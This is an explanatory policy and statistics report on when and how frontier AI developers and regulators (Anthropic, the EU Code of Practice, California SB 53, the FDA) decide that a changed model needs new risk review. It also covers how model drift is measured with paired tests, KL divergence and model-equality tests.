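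Anthropic attributes its new approach partly to the difficulty of interpreting tests. It found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, because some models had clearly approached a threshold but it could not tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

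In this situation, a precise rule about when to test has limited value because the tests may be inconclusive. A written argument that brings together test results, safeguards and the likely routes to harm may be more informative, and Anthropic wants its Risk Reports to provide one.

However, uncertainty about what the results mean doesn't justify dropping a rule about when to review a model. Anthropic could have written a Risk Report after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and in its announcement it gave no argument against doing so.

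Anthropic did explain its broader reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues cite the revision as evidence that companies can change their policies more transparently. Zhu, however, finds that Anthropic's account, which he puts at more than 14,000 words, failed to identify 58 of 86 material changes. Both can be right, because Anthropic could explain why it wanted more flexibility without identifying everything it had made more flexible.

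### Review by the calendar

With a fixed date, nobody has to judge whether a change is significant. Anyone can check whether Anthropic has published a Risk Report within six months of the last one, and staff cannot delay the next report by deciding that recent changes are minor. A regular report can also pick up gradual changes in safeguards or in how people use a model, even if the company cannot measure them as drift.

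Other companies have made similar commitments. In the policies that Stelling and colleagues graded, Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to see what fine-tuning and new tools had added. G42 promised to report on its capability evaluations to its senior managers at least as often.

A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to the speed of progress. If growth is 35-fold a year, as Anthropic estimates, a Risk Report published at the end of the permitted interval would come more than a month after the old fourfold rule would have required an assessment.

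Some models could wait even longer. Since July 2026, each report has only had to describe Anthropic's models as they stood on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. The company expects this to make thorough reports easier to produce, because staff need not make last-minute additions about very recent changes. A model released the day after the chosen date could miss one report and wait about seven months for the next. If Anthropic judged the model significantly more capable than its predecessors, it would have to publish an analysis at release. Scheduled reports are therefore mainly useful for catching models that the company has wrongly judged to be unremarkable, but this may take months.

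### Assessing every release

The simplest rule would be to assess every model before release. The developer would not need a baseline or a definition of significance, and outsiders could check compliance by looking for a published assessment of each model. Google's rule for first releases comes close to this. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, but not a Risk Report.

The main objection is the work involved. Anthropic had already found full assessments every three months too frequent, and many releases differ little from one another. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers wouldn't need a new one for each release.

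Even this rule would leave some decisions to judgement, because companies update their models often and someone has to decide whether each update is a new model, a new version or too small to count as a release. Under Google's policy, an update classed as a new model normally needs a full assessment, but a later version needs one only if it meets the two conditions. A rule that applied only at release would also miss models kept for internal use, including those that help to develop a company's next models.

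A less demanding option would be for developers to run a screening test on every release and publish the result, with a short explanation of why they did or did not investigate further. Google already makes a suitable comparison after post-training, and Anthropic published a decision of this kind for Opus 4.1. Staff would still have to judge what counts as significant, but outsiders could see each decision, including decisions not to investigate further.

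## How regulators decide that a changed model needs new review

Companies can rewrite their own review triggers, as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NAVER have done, but they can't change the law. Yet public rules on changed models also seldom set a numerical threshold. Regulators in the European Union and the United States mostly ask whether a change is "material" or "substantial", and they usually let the developer decide first. Their rules differ more in what the developer must do if the change qualifies, and in who sees the developer's reasons.

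### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. Independent experts drafted the Code, and it came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

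The Code's *Safety and Security* chapter provides for screening tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment at certain moments. The developer runs the screening tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that it chooses and must describe and justify in a written safety framework. It can define these points by time, training compute, inference compute, stage of development, user access or "affordances", such as the tools that a model can use. The Code sets no figures, so a developer could keep something like Anthropic's old fourfold rule, test once a month, or test whenever it connects the model to a new tool, if it can justify the choice.

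A worrying screening result, a serious incident or something the developer learns by monitoring the model after release can lead to a full assessment. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and begins again. The evaluations in a full assessment must meet much stricter standards than the screening tests, and the Code considers 20 business days a suitable minimum for most of them. A developer must always complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market, though it may reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

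When the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin to allow for improvements after the assessment and for tests that understate the model's abilities. These are the quantities *g* and *e* in the earlier rule for safety buffers, and the Code leaves the developer to estimate both.

### Review when the justification no longer holds

Before release, the developer must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. After release, if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined", it must update the report and carry out a new full assessment.

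With this trigger, the developer checks a changed model against a justification as well as an earlier model. If a model's score on the imaginary biology exam rises from 78 to 81, Google's own policy might not require another assessment, because the gain must also be material. Under the Code, it is enough that the change weakens the justification, so Google might have to assess a model for the EU that it wouldn't have to assess under its own policy.

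One example of reasonable grounds in the Code is that a condition on the developer's own list has been met. Another is a material change in the model's capabilities, affordances or propensities, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute. Because the Code includes propensities, it is one of the few rules under which behavioural drift can trigger a review.

A model can also need review when nothing about it has changed. Customers may start using it in a materially different way, or someone may report a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. Researchers may develop much better tests, or show that the old tests poorly predicted behaviour outside the laboratory. A rule based only on drift would miss these cases because the model and its baseline would still be the same.

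If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change in the EU. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for the assessment. The developer must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith and has already received an interim report containing the main justification.

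The Code also requires a developer to update the report at least every six months, based on a full assessment, for any model that is among its most capable on the market. The developer can skip the update only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

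The exception for an approaching successor spares the company work on a model it is about to surpass. But the older model may stay on sale for years, and once its successor is out, it may no longer count as one of the company's most capable. The six-monthly duty would then end, and the developer would have to reassess the older model only if the justification failed, even though customers might still be finding better ways to use it.

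The best argument for the Code's approach is that developers must reassess a model whenever their reasons for releasing it no longer hold, whatever the cause. The weakness is that a vague justification is hard to disprove. If a company writes that a model is safe because it scores below 80 on a named test, anyone with access to the report can tell when that stops being true. But few events would clearly disprove a claim that the overall risk is acceptable given the company's safeguards. The Code addresses this by requiring a detailed justification and a list of the conditions that would invalidate it, but the AI Office has to enforce both requirements.

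The AI Office may not have the staff to do so. When the Code came out, the experts who chaired the drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people. They said existing staff faced constant urgent deadlines and nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the compute threshold.

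The European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. In the July 2026 version of its questions and answers on the Code, it said that for the first year it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so its triggers could change by mid-2027.

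### Models that resemble one already assessed

Developers often release several related models at once. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's large, medium and small models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) as an example. The speaker says that if Anthropic trained all three together and showed that Opus was safe, it could apply similar safeguards to the other two and would have little more to do for them. The talk may describe a draft, and the final Code requires somewhat more, but the purpose is still to concentrate the work on the most dangerous model.

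Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a developer first needs a safe reference model. The developer then compares the new model with it separately for each systemic risk, so the new model could qualify for lighter treatment on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

A safe reference model must normally have been through a full assessment in which its developer found the risk acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the Model Report. The company making the comparison must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company knows this about its own models, and about another company's model if it has everything it needs to assess that model fully, including the weights. Showing enough knowledge of a rival's closed model would be much harder. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's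 risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the developer must look for ways the model could cause harm and find none that is materially different from those for the reference model. Second, the developer must run quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially increase the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier. The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin when measurement error or missing information leaves it unsure.

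Suppose the reference model scores 50 on the biology exam and a smaller model scores 48. The smaller model meets the benchmark condition. It still wouldn't qualify for the exemption if the developer had connected it to laboratory robots, since this would open a new route to harm, or if staff knew that training it to be more agreeable had made it more likely to answer dangerous questions. But the benchmarks in this comparison measure only what a model can do, and Appendix 2 does not require one that would reveal a change in its behaviour. Such a change prevents the exemption only if the developer knows about it or has other reasonable grounds for concern.

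If a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for a systemic risk, the developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. It also does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer no longer has to make the six-monthly updates.

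The developer must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and decide whether the risks are acceptable. It must also send the AI Office a Model Report that explains how both models meet the criteria. METR (2025) included a section on similarly safe or safer models in a sample safety framework that companies can copy and adapt. The exemption is easiest to justify when the new model is clearly weaker than the old one. An independent evaluator who has spent a month on Opus would probably learn little from another month on Haiku. The objection is that outside evaluation is most useful when a company is wrong about its own model, yet the company decides whether the new model needs that evaluation.

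A reference model can lose its status, for example because researchers discover a dangerous ability that the original assessment missed. The developer of any model that relied on it then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete all the work it had skipped. The dependent model can stay on the market in the meantime. Six months is a long time if the discovery applies to both models, but it is best seen as the limit for replacing the paperwork, since the Code's other rules may require the developer to act on a danger sooner. For example, a serious incident involving a similar model is one of the listed grounds for updating a Model Report, and the Code counts safe reference models as similar.

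### Whether an exempted model can become the next reference

The Code does not state whether a model that used these exemptions can serve as a safe reference model. The EU has adopted a last-assessed baseline if only fully evaluated models qualify, but the reference can behave like a rolling baseline if exempted models qualify too.

There is a reasonable argument that a model can qualify as a reference model even if its developer lawfully skipped an outside evaluation. A reference model must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", and the exemptions are part of the rules for that process, so the developer has done everything the Code required. It has also met Appendix 2's other requirements by deciding that the risks are acceptable and sending its Model Report to the AI Office.

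The rule on reference models that lose their status suggests the opposite. It requires the developer of a dependent model to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. It would be odd to say that a developer with parts left to complete had already completed the process. The Code also directs signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. On balance, the text seems to favour requiring a reference model that has gone through the complete process, but a company could defend the opposite reading.

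Suppose the original reference model scores 50 on the biology exam, each new version scores one point more than the last, and the developer treats each increase as minor and the risk as materially unchanged. If every version can become the next reference, the tenth new version scores 60 and an independent evaluator may never have tested it. If the developer must compare every version with the original, it has to explain a ten-point gap by then, and will probably need a full evaluation long before. Even on the permissive reading, the developer would have to decide each time that the risk was acceptable, and the AI Office would receive ten Model Reports in which it could spot the trend.

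The Code makes a clearer exception for older models. Any model that was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared can be a safe reference model without having completed the full process. The drafting chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. Without this exception, developers would have had no reference model at first, because no model had yet been assessed under the Code.

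The exception assumes that models already in public use were acceptable, although nobody had assessed them by the new standard. A developer can't use an older model for comparison if it has reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable, and it has to compare safeguards as well as abilities. A new model as capable as Opus 4 but without the stronger protections Anthropic gave Opus 4 wouldn't qualify for the exception. The exception becomes less important at the frontier over time, because new flagship models are too capable to match anything released before July 2025, but it will remain useful for small models.

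### The one-third rule for companies that modify another firm's model

Regulators applying the AI Act also have to decide whether a changed model is still the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the same developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of that lifecycle. A developer could therefore fine-tune a model every month for two years and legally still have one model. The developer must review changes because it has a continuing duty to assess risk, and following the Code's rules on Model Reports is one way to meet that duty.

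When another company modifies a model, the Commission considers that company the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guidelines treat the use of more than one-third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

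Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A company that adapts the model for legal work using 5 × 10²³ FLOP has used less than 1% of the original compute and takes on no new duties as a provider. If it instead uses 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for further training, it becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the original posed systemic risk, the modified one legally counts as posing it too, and the company must notify the Commission and carry out its own risk assessments.

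The Commission chose a fraction because the cost of training depends on a model's size. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable weights), *N*, multiplied by the number of training examples, *D*. If a company trains the same model on *d* further examples, the ratio of new compute to old is

(*N* × *d*) / (*N* × *D*) = *d*/*D*

The size of the model cancels out, so in simple cases the one-third rule tests whether the modifier has used a third as much data as the original developer. A threshold in absolute FLOP would have been easier to reach on a large model than on a small one, even if both companies had used the same amount of data.

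Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't reasonably know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace it with one of the AI Act's general thresholds. The cutoff is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission normally begins to treat a model as general-purpose at 10²³ FLOP.

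| What the modifier knows about the original model | Compute above which it becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| It took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| It poses systemic risk, compute unknown | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| It took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| It does not pose systemic risk, compute unknown | about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The substitute thresholds can be much lower than the real ones. A company that uses 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model in the first row stays below the real threshold if it knows the original figure, but is at about three times the substitute threshold if it neither knows nor can estimate that figure. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure, though the developer may have no reason to share it.

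The guidelines' rules on modifiers do not specify whether successive modifications add up. Suppose a company adds 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training to a model originally trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then adds the same amount again six months later. Each round uses 20% of the original compute, for a total of 40%. If the company compares that total with the original model, it has crossed the threshold. If it treats its own first version as the new original, the second round is only 1.2 ÷ 7.2, or about 17%. Further rounds of the same size would be even smaller percentages, so the company could double the model's training compute without ever becoming a provider.

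The European Commission would have grounds to reject that calculation. One-third is only an indicative criterion, and the test is whether the modification has significantly changed the model. The Commission also says, in its questions and answers on the guidelines, that it must consider each case individually. A company that divided one large project into small rounds would be taking a risk. The case is less clear if two unconnected companies each add 20%, since neither company's change reaches one-third on its own.

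Because the one-third rule is numerical, a company can work out in advance whether it applies, and thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes can ignore it. The rule also leaves the original developer responsible for small modifications. The Commission reasons that this developer can't be expected to foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. But the developer can expect people to try small ones, so the Code requires safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning intended to remove them.

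This threshold can miss dangerous modifications, because a company could use far less than a third of the original compute to make a model comply with harmful requests or to train it on specialised biological data. If the original developer has published the weights, it can't take them back when this happens. The Commission accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability and that few modifications currently reach the threshold. It describes the rule as mainly meant for the future.

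### California's rule for substantially modified models

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material modifications. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls under the law if its developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to modify it. The EU guidelines leave open whether to add up compute in this way.

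California's frontier AI law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report must come before deployment, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law targets catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

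SB 53 requires large developers, those with revenues above $500 million a year, to publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law does not define "substantially modified", so companies in effect write their own review triggers. They are legally required to follow them, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

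This leaves companies with a lot of freedom. One could promise a report after every change to a model's weights, while another could treat a model as substantially modified only when it crosses a capability threshold, so a rise from 50 to 79 on the biology exam would not count. The law appears to set no minimum that would rule out the second policy, although a court might decide that such a large gain is substantial in the ordinary sense.

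The law makes it harder for a company to change its threshold for review without disclosing it. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, explains that a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that raised its threshold for treating a model as substantially modified would arguably have to explain why. Zhu found that companies often failed to mention such changes when they revised their voluntary policies. As DLA Piper points out, however, the law doesn't define "material modification" either, so a company might decide that its change was too small to need a justification.

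California also requires less than the EU once a change meets its threshold. The Code requires the developer of a materially changed model to complete a new full assessment, while SB 53 requires it to publish a report. A large developer must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its own framework, but smaller ones only have to give basic information, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. If a large developer's framework did not call for new tests after a certain change, its report might contain little new information.

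Supporters can argue that a duty requiring companies only to keep their own promises is easier to meet and to enforce. Regulators check whether a company did what it promised and don't have to decide how much drift is dangerous, which companies themselves have struggled to do. The public can also compare the promises. The main objection is that a company with a weak definition of reportable change can comply fully while reporting very little.

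### Approval before the change is made

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has gone furthest in approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that improves with more data, because each retraining might require a new application. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make any change that follows the plan without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

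A plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for making them, covering the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, the tests each new version must pass and how it will tell users about the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another and their combined effect.

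For example, software might examine chest X-rays and move patients who may have a collapsed lung to the top of the doctor's list. At approval, it catches 90% of real cases and correctly clears 85% of healthy patients. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, but a new version can be released only if it still reaches both figures on a fixed set of X-rays that weren't used in training. If the next version scores 93% and 86%, the manufacturer can release it straight away. A version that scores 95% and 80% fails, although it catches more collapsed lungs, because it would raise too many false alarms. If the manufacturer wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to apply again, since a plan can't cover a new medical purpose.

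The choice of test matters here just as it does for general-purpose models. The plan in this example compares every version with the same two figures, so performance can never fall below them on that test. If it had allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the one before, five updates could have lowered performance by five points without breaking the plan. Congress also requires manufacturers to use the version that the FDA authorised as the baseline for a new device, not a version later changed under a plan. This requirement affects long chains of device clearances.

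The advantage of this approach is that an independent reviewer examines the pass mark before anyone knows how the next version will score, and the manufacturer can then quickly release updates that meet it. But the FDA has to trust the manufacturer to run the tests properly, since it doesn't approve each result. It can also authorise only changes that someone has anticipated. Anticipating changes is realistic for software with one narrow task. A developer of a general-purpose model could write a similar plan for storing its weights less precisely, but could hardly list everything the model might learn from another large round of training.

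Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and they need another after a "substantial modification". Unlike SB 53, the Act defines the term. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

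Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that keeps learning after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. For example, a bank's lending software might update itself each month using recent repayments. If the documentation describes these updates and how the provider will keep the system accurate and compliant, the provider won't need a new assessment every month. It will need one if it starts using the same software to choose job applicants.

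Without this provision, a system that learned continuously might need new assessments indefinitely. However, Article 43(4) sets no limit on how far the system may move from its starting point, as long as the documentation covers the change. The provider of a medical device has to persuade the FDA that its plan for future changes is sound. But for most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, including recruitment and lending, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so the same company writes and approves the plan.

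## How divergence is measured and where the threshold is put

Any review trigger based on drift, whether a number or an expert's opinion, requires someone to measure how far a model has moved from its baseline. These measurements are noisy because a test has a limited number of questions and a model may answer the same question differently on another run. With several thousand questions, a developer can usually detect a one-point change in a benchmark score after a modest update. It is much harder to detect a change in a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand conversations, or to show that nothing important has changed.

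### Score differences and disagreement rates

The most common measure is the score difference. If the baseline model answers a fraction *p*₀ of the questions correctly and the new model answers *p*₁, the difference is

*d* = *p*₁ − *p*₀

A model that goes from 50% to 52% has gained two points. But a model can change a good deal without changing its score, since new mistakes can cancel out new successes. The disagreement rate captures this by counting the questions on which the two versions get different results. Suppose both versions take a test of *N* questions, and the baseline alone is right on *b* of them while the new model alone is right on *c*. Then

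disagreement rate = (*b* + *c*)/*N*

score difference = (*c* − *b*)/*N*

If *N* is 1,000, *b* is 40 and *c* is 60, the versions disagree on 10% of the questions and the score has risen by two points. If *b* and *c* were both 50, the disagreement rate would be the same but the score wouldn't have moved.

Developers can apply the same measure to behaviour. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose recording whether each version answers a request, declines it, refers it to a person or authorises an action, then counting the requests whose outcome changes. They don't treat every change as a failure, because the new version may be right to decline something the old one answered. This count misses changes in what a model says when both versions answer, so a developer would have to grade the answers too.

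An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran one of Meta's Llama models twice on about 25,000 questions, then again with different software and hardware. Rounding errors in the calculations flipped the results on 1.3% to 2.8% of the questions, although in theory the answers should have stayed the same. The paper cites earlier work in which the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, varied by up to 9% for similar reasons. A developer therefore needs to compare repeated runs of the baseline before it can tell how much disagreement an update has caused.

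Fixed cut-offs can raise false alarms and miss real declines. Kübler and colleagues took two rules of thumb from earlier research and applied them to compressed versions of the Llama model. One rule flags a fall in accuracy of more than two points, and the other flags disagreement with the original model on 5% or more of the questions. One version disagreed with the original on 8.7% of the questions but scored just as well, so the disagreement rule raised a false alarm. Another version lost 0.8 points, far more than chance would explain, but the accuracy rule missed it.

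### How many trials a small difference takes

Suppose two models each score about 50% on 1,000 questions marked right or wrong. If the developer treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference, meaning the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, is

SE = √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*) = √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 2.2 points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 4.4 points, so a new model that scores four points higher may not have improved.

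A developer also wants a good chance of noticing a real gain, which statisticians call the power of a test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses a standard rule that a test has 80% power to detect a difference of 2.8 standard errors. To detect a gain of one point, a developer would therefore need

*n* = 2.8² × (0.25 + 0.25)/0.01² ≈ 39,000 questions per model

Few benchmarks are that long. MMLU-Pro, a large test of general knowledge, has about 12,000 questions.

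Developers can measure the difference between two models much more precisely by giving both the same questions and comparing their results question by question. Questions on which the models agree provide no evidence about which is better. If the models are equally good and disagree on a fraction *r* of *N* questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is √(*r*/*N*). At a disagreement rate of 10%, the standard error on a 1,000-question test is one percentage point, and a developer needs about 7,800 questions to detect a one-point gain.

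In the earlier example, the new model did better on 60 of the 100 disagreements. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 100 tosses produce 60 or more heads only about 3% of the time. A developer that ignored the pairing would dismiss the same two-point gain because it falls well within the 4.4-point margin.

Kübler and colleagues use this method, known as McNemar's test, and report that it can detect a fall of 0.3 points on about 20,000 questions. The evidence for that figure is thin, because the fall was statistically significant under only two of their three ways of combining benchmarks. Their evidence for falls of 0.6 and 0.8 points is much stronger. They also show how to run such tests with fewer questions. When they ran the baseline ten times with some randomness, it got the same result every time on nearly half the questions in MMLU-Pro.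 Leaving these out kept more than 85% of the questions on which the baseline and two compressed versions disagreed.

Pairing helps less when a developer compares models from two different generations, because the models disagree on more questions. At a disagreement rate of 40%, detecting a one-point gain would take about 31,000 questions. But new generations often bring much larger gains, which are easier to detect.

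Rare behaviour is a more serious problem. Suppose the baseline model gives dangerous help in 0.1% of conversations and an update doubles the rate to 0.2%. In 1,000 trials, the developer should expect one case from the baseline and two from the new model, which is almost no evidence of a change. Detecting the rise with 80% power would take about 23,500 trials per model. Yet if a million people each had one such conversation a day, the update would cause another 1,000 incidents daily.

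Using prompts designed to provoke the behaviour reduces the number of trials needed. If the baseline gives dangerous help on 10% of these prompts and the new model on 20%, about 200 trials per model are enough to detect the difference. But the test no longer measures how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

| Change to detect with 80% power | How the developer compares the models | Trials per model |
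|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | Scores treated as unrelated | 39,000 |
| 50% to 51% | Same questions, 10% disagreement | 7,800 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | Scores treated as unrelated | 23,500 |
| 10% to 20% | Scores treated as unrelated | 200 |

These figures assume that the trials are independent. A thousand rewordings of ten requests provide much less information than a thousand different requests. More trials also can't correct an unfair comparison. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to prompt both models the same way, check that test questions haven't leaked into the training data, and compare models at similar stages of development.

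### Kullback-Leibler divergence and the population stability index

Behaviour often has more than two possible outcomes, and a developer may want a single figure for how much the whole pattern has changed. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the baseline produces outcome *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the new model does. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

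Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much worse the new model's probabilities predict the baseline's behaviour than the baseline's own probabilities do. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and infinite if the baseline sometimes does something the new model never does. The result also depends on which model is used to predict the other. If the baseline refuses 90% of a set of dangerous requests and the new model refuses 80%, the divergence is about 0.037 when the new model is used to predict the baseline and 0.044 when the baseline is used to predict the new model.

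A developer can calculate this figure precisely for each token (a word or part of a word), because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The figure is much harder to estimate from finished answers, since a model may never write the same long answer twice.

The population stability index adds together the divergences in both directions:

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

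Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of the old and new populations that fall in category *i*. Lenders use the index to check whether current loan applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit score. They usually sort applicants into about ten bands by score. By custom, they consider the population stable if the index is below 0.1, investigate if it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and treat anything higher as a major shift that may require a new scoring model.

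These cut-offs would be a poor guide to the safety of an AI model. In the refusal example, the new model complies with twice as many dangerous requests, but the index is only 0.08, which a lender would call stable. The index treats all outcomes alike, however dangerous, so a change in a rare one barely affects it. If a model's rate of dangerous help rose twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%, the index would be only about 0.06.

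The cut-offs also aren't adjusted for sample size. If the population hasn't changed, an index with ten equal bands still averages nearly 0.2 when each sample has only 100 people, compared with about 0.002 when each has 10,000. A developer could still use the index to notice that customers have started making different kinds of requests, which is similar to its purpose in lending.

### Tests that compare whole answers

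A two-sample test takes answers from two models, or from one model at two times, and checks whether they could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for customers who suspect that a company is serving them an altered model. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance based on how similar the answers are to one another:

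MMD = (average similarity within *P*) + (average similarity within *Q*) − 2 × (average similarity between *P* and *Q*)

One test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token. If the two models being compared are the same, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other as much as two answers from a single model resemble each other, so the distance between the two sets of answers should be close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, a tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time.

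In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and compared the first 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models they had compressed or altered to watermark their text. It could also detect fine-tuning after one pass through a small set of examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than $1.

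Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two possible first tokens. A slight change to the model shifts that split, so a few short answers can reveal it. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, their method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the next-best method that also saw only the text scored 0.61. Their method still scored 0.87 when they had fine-tuned the model for a single step. These results come from models with up to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. But the method also found lasting changes in 8 of 53 commercial services over 23 days, and one of those changes matched a model switch listed in the company's public changelog.

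If a service reveals the probabilities behind its answers, testers can monitor those. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. An auditor who has a trusted copy of the model can use the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then checks where the service's answer ranks among them by probability. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The prompts look like ordinary traffic, so the company can't easily recognise the test and send the auditor to a better model.

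These tests are poorly suited to a developer deciding whether to review its own model. The developer already knows it has changed the model, and a test that can detect one step of fine-tuning would trigger a review after every update. A large distance also isn't necessarily a sign of danger. When Gao and colleagues compared distance with differences in accuracy on a coding test, distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation. The tests are more useful to outsiders, who can check whether a company has changed a model it claims to have left alone.

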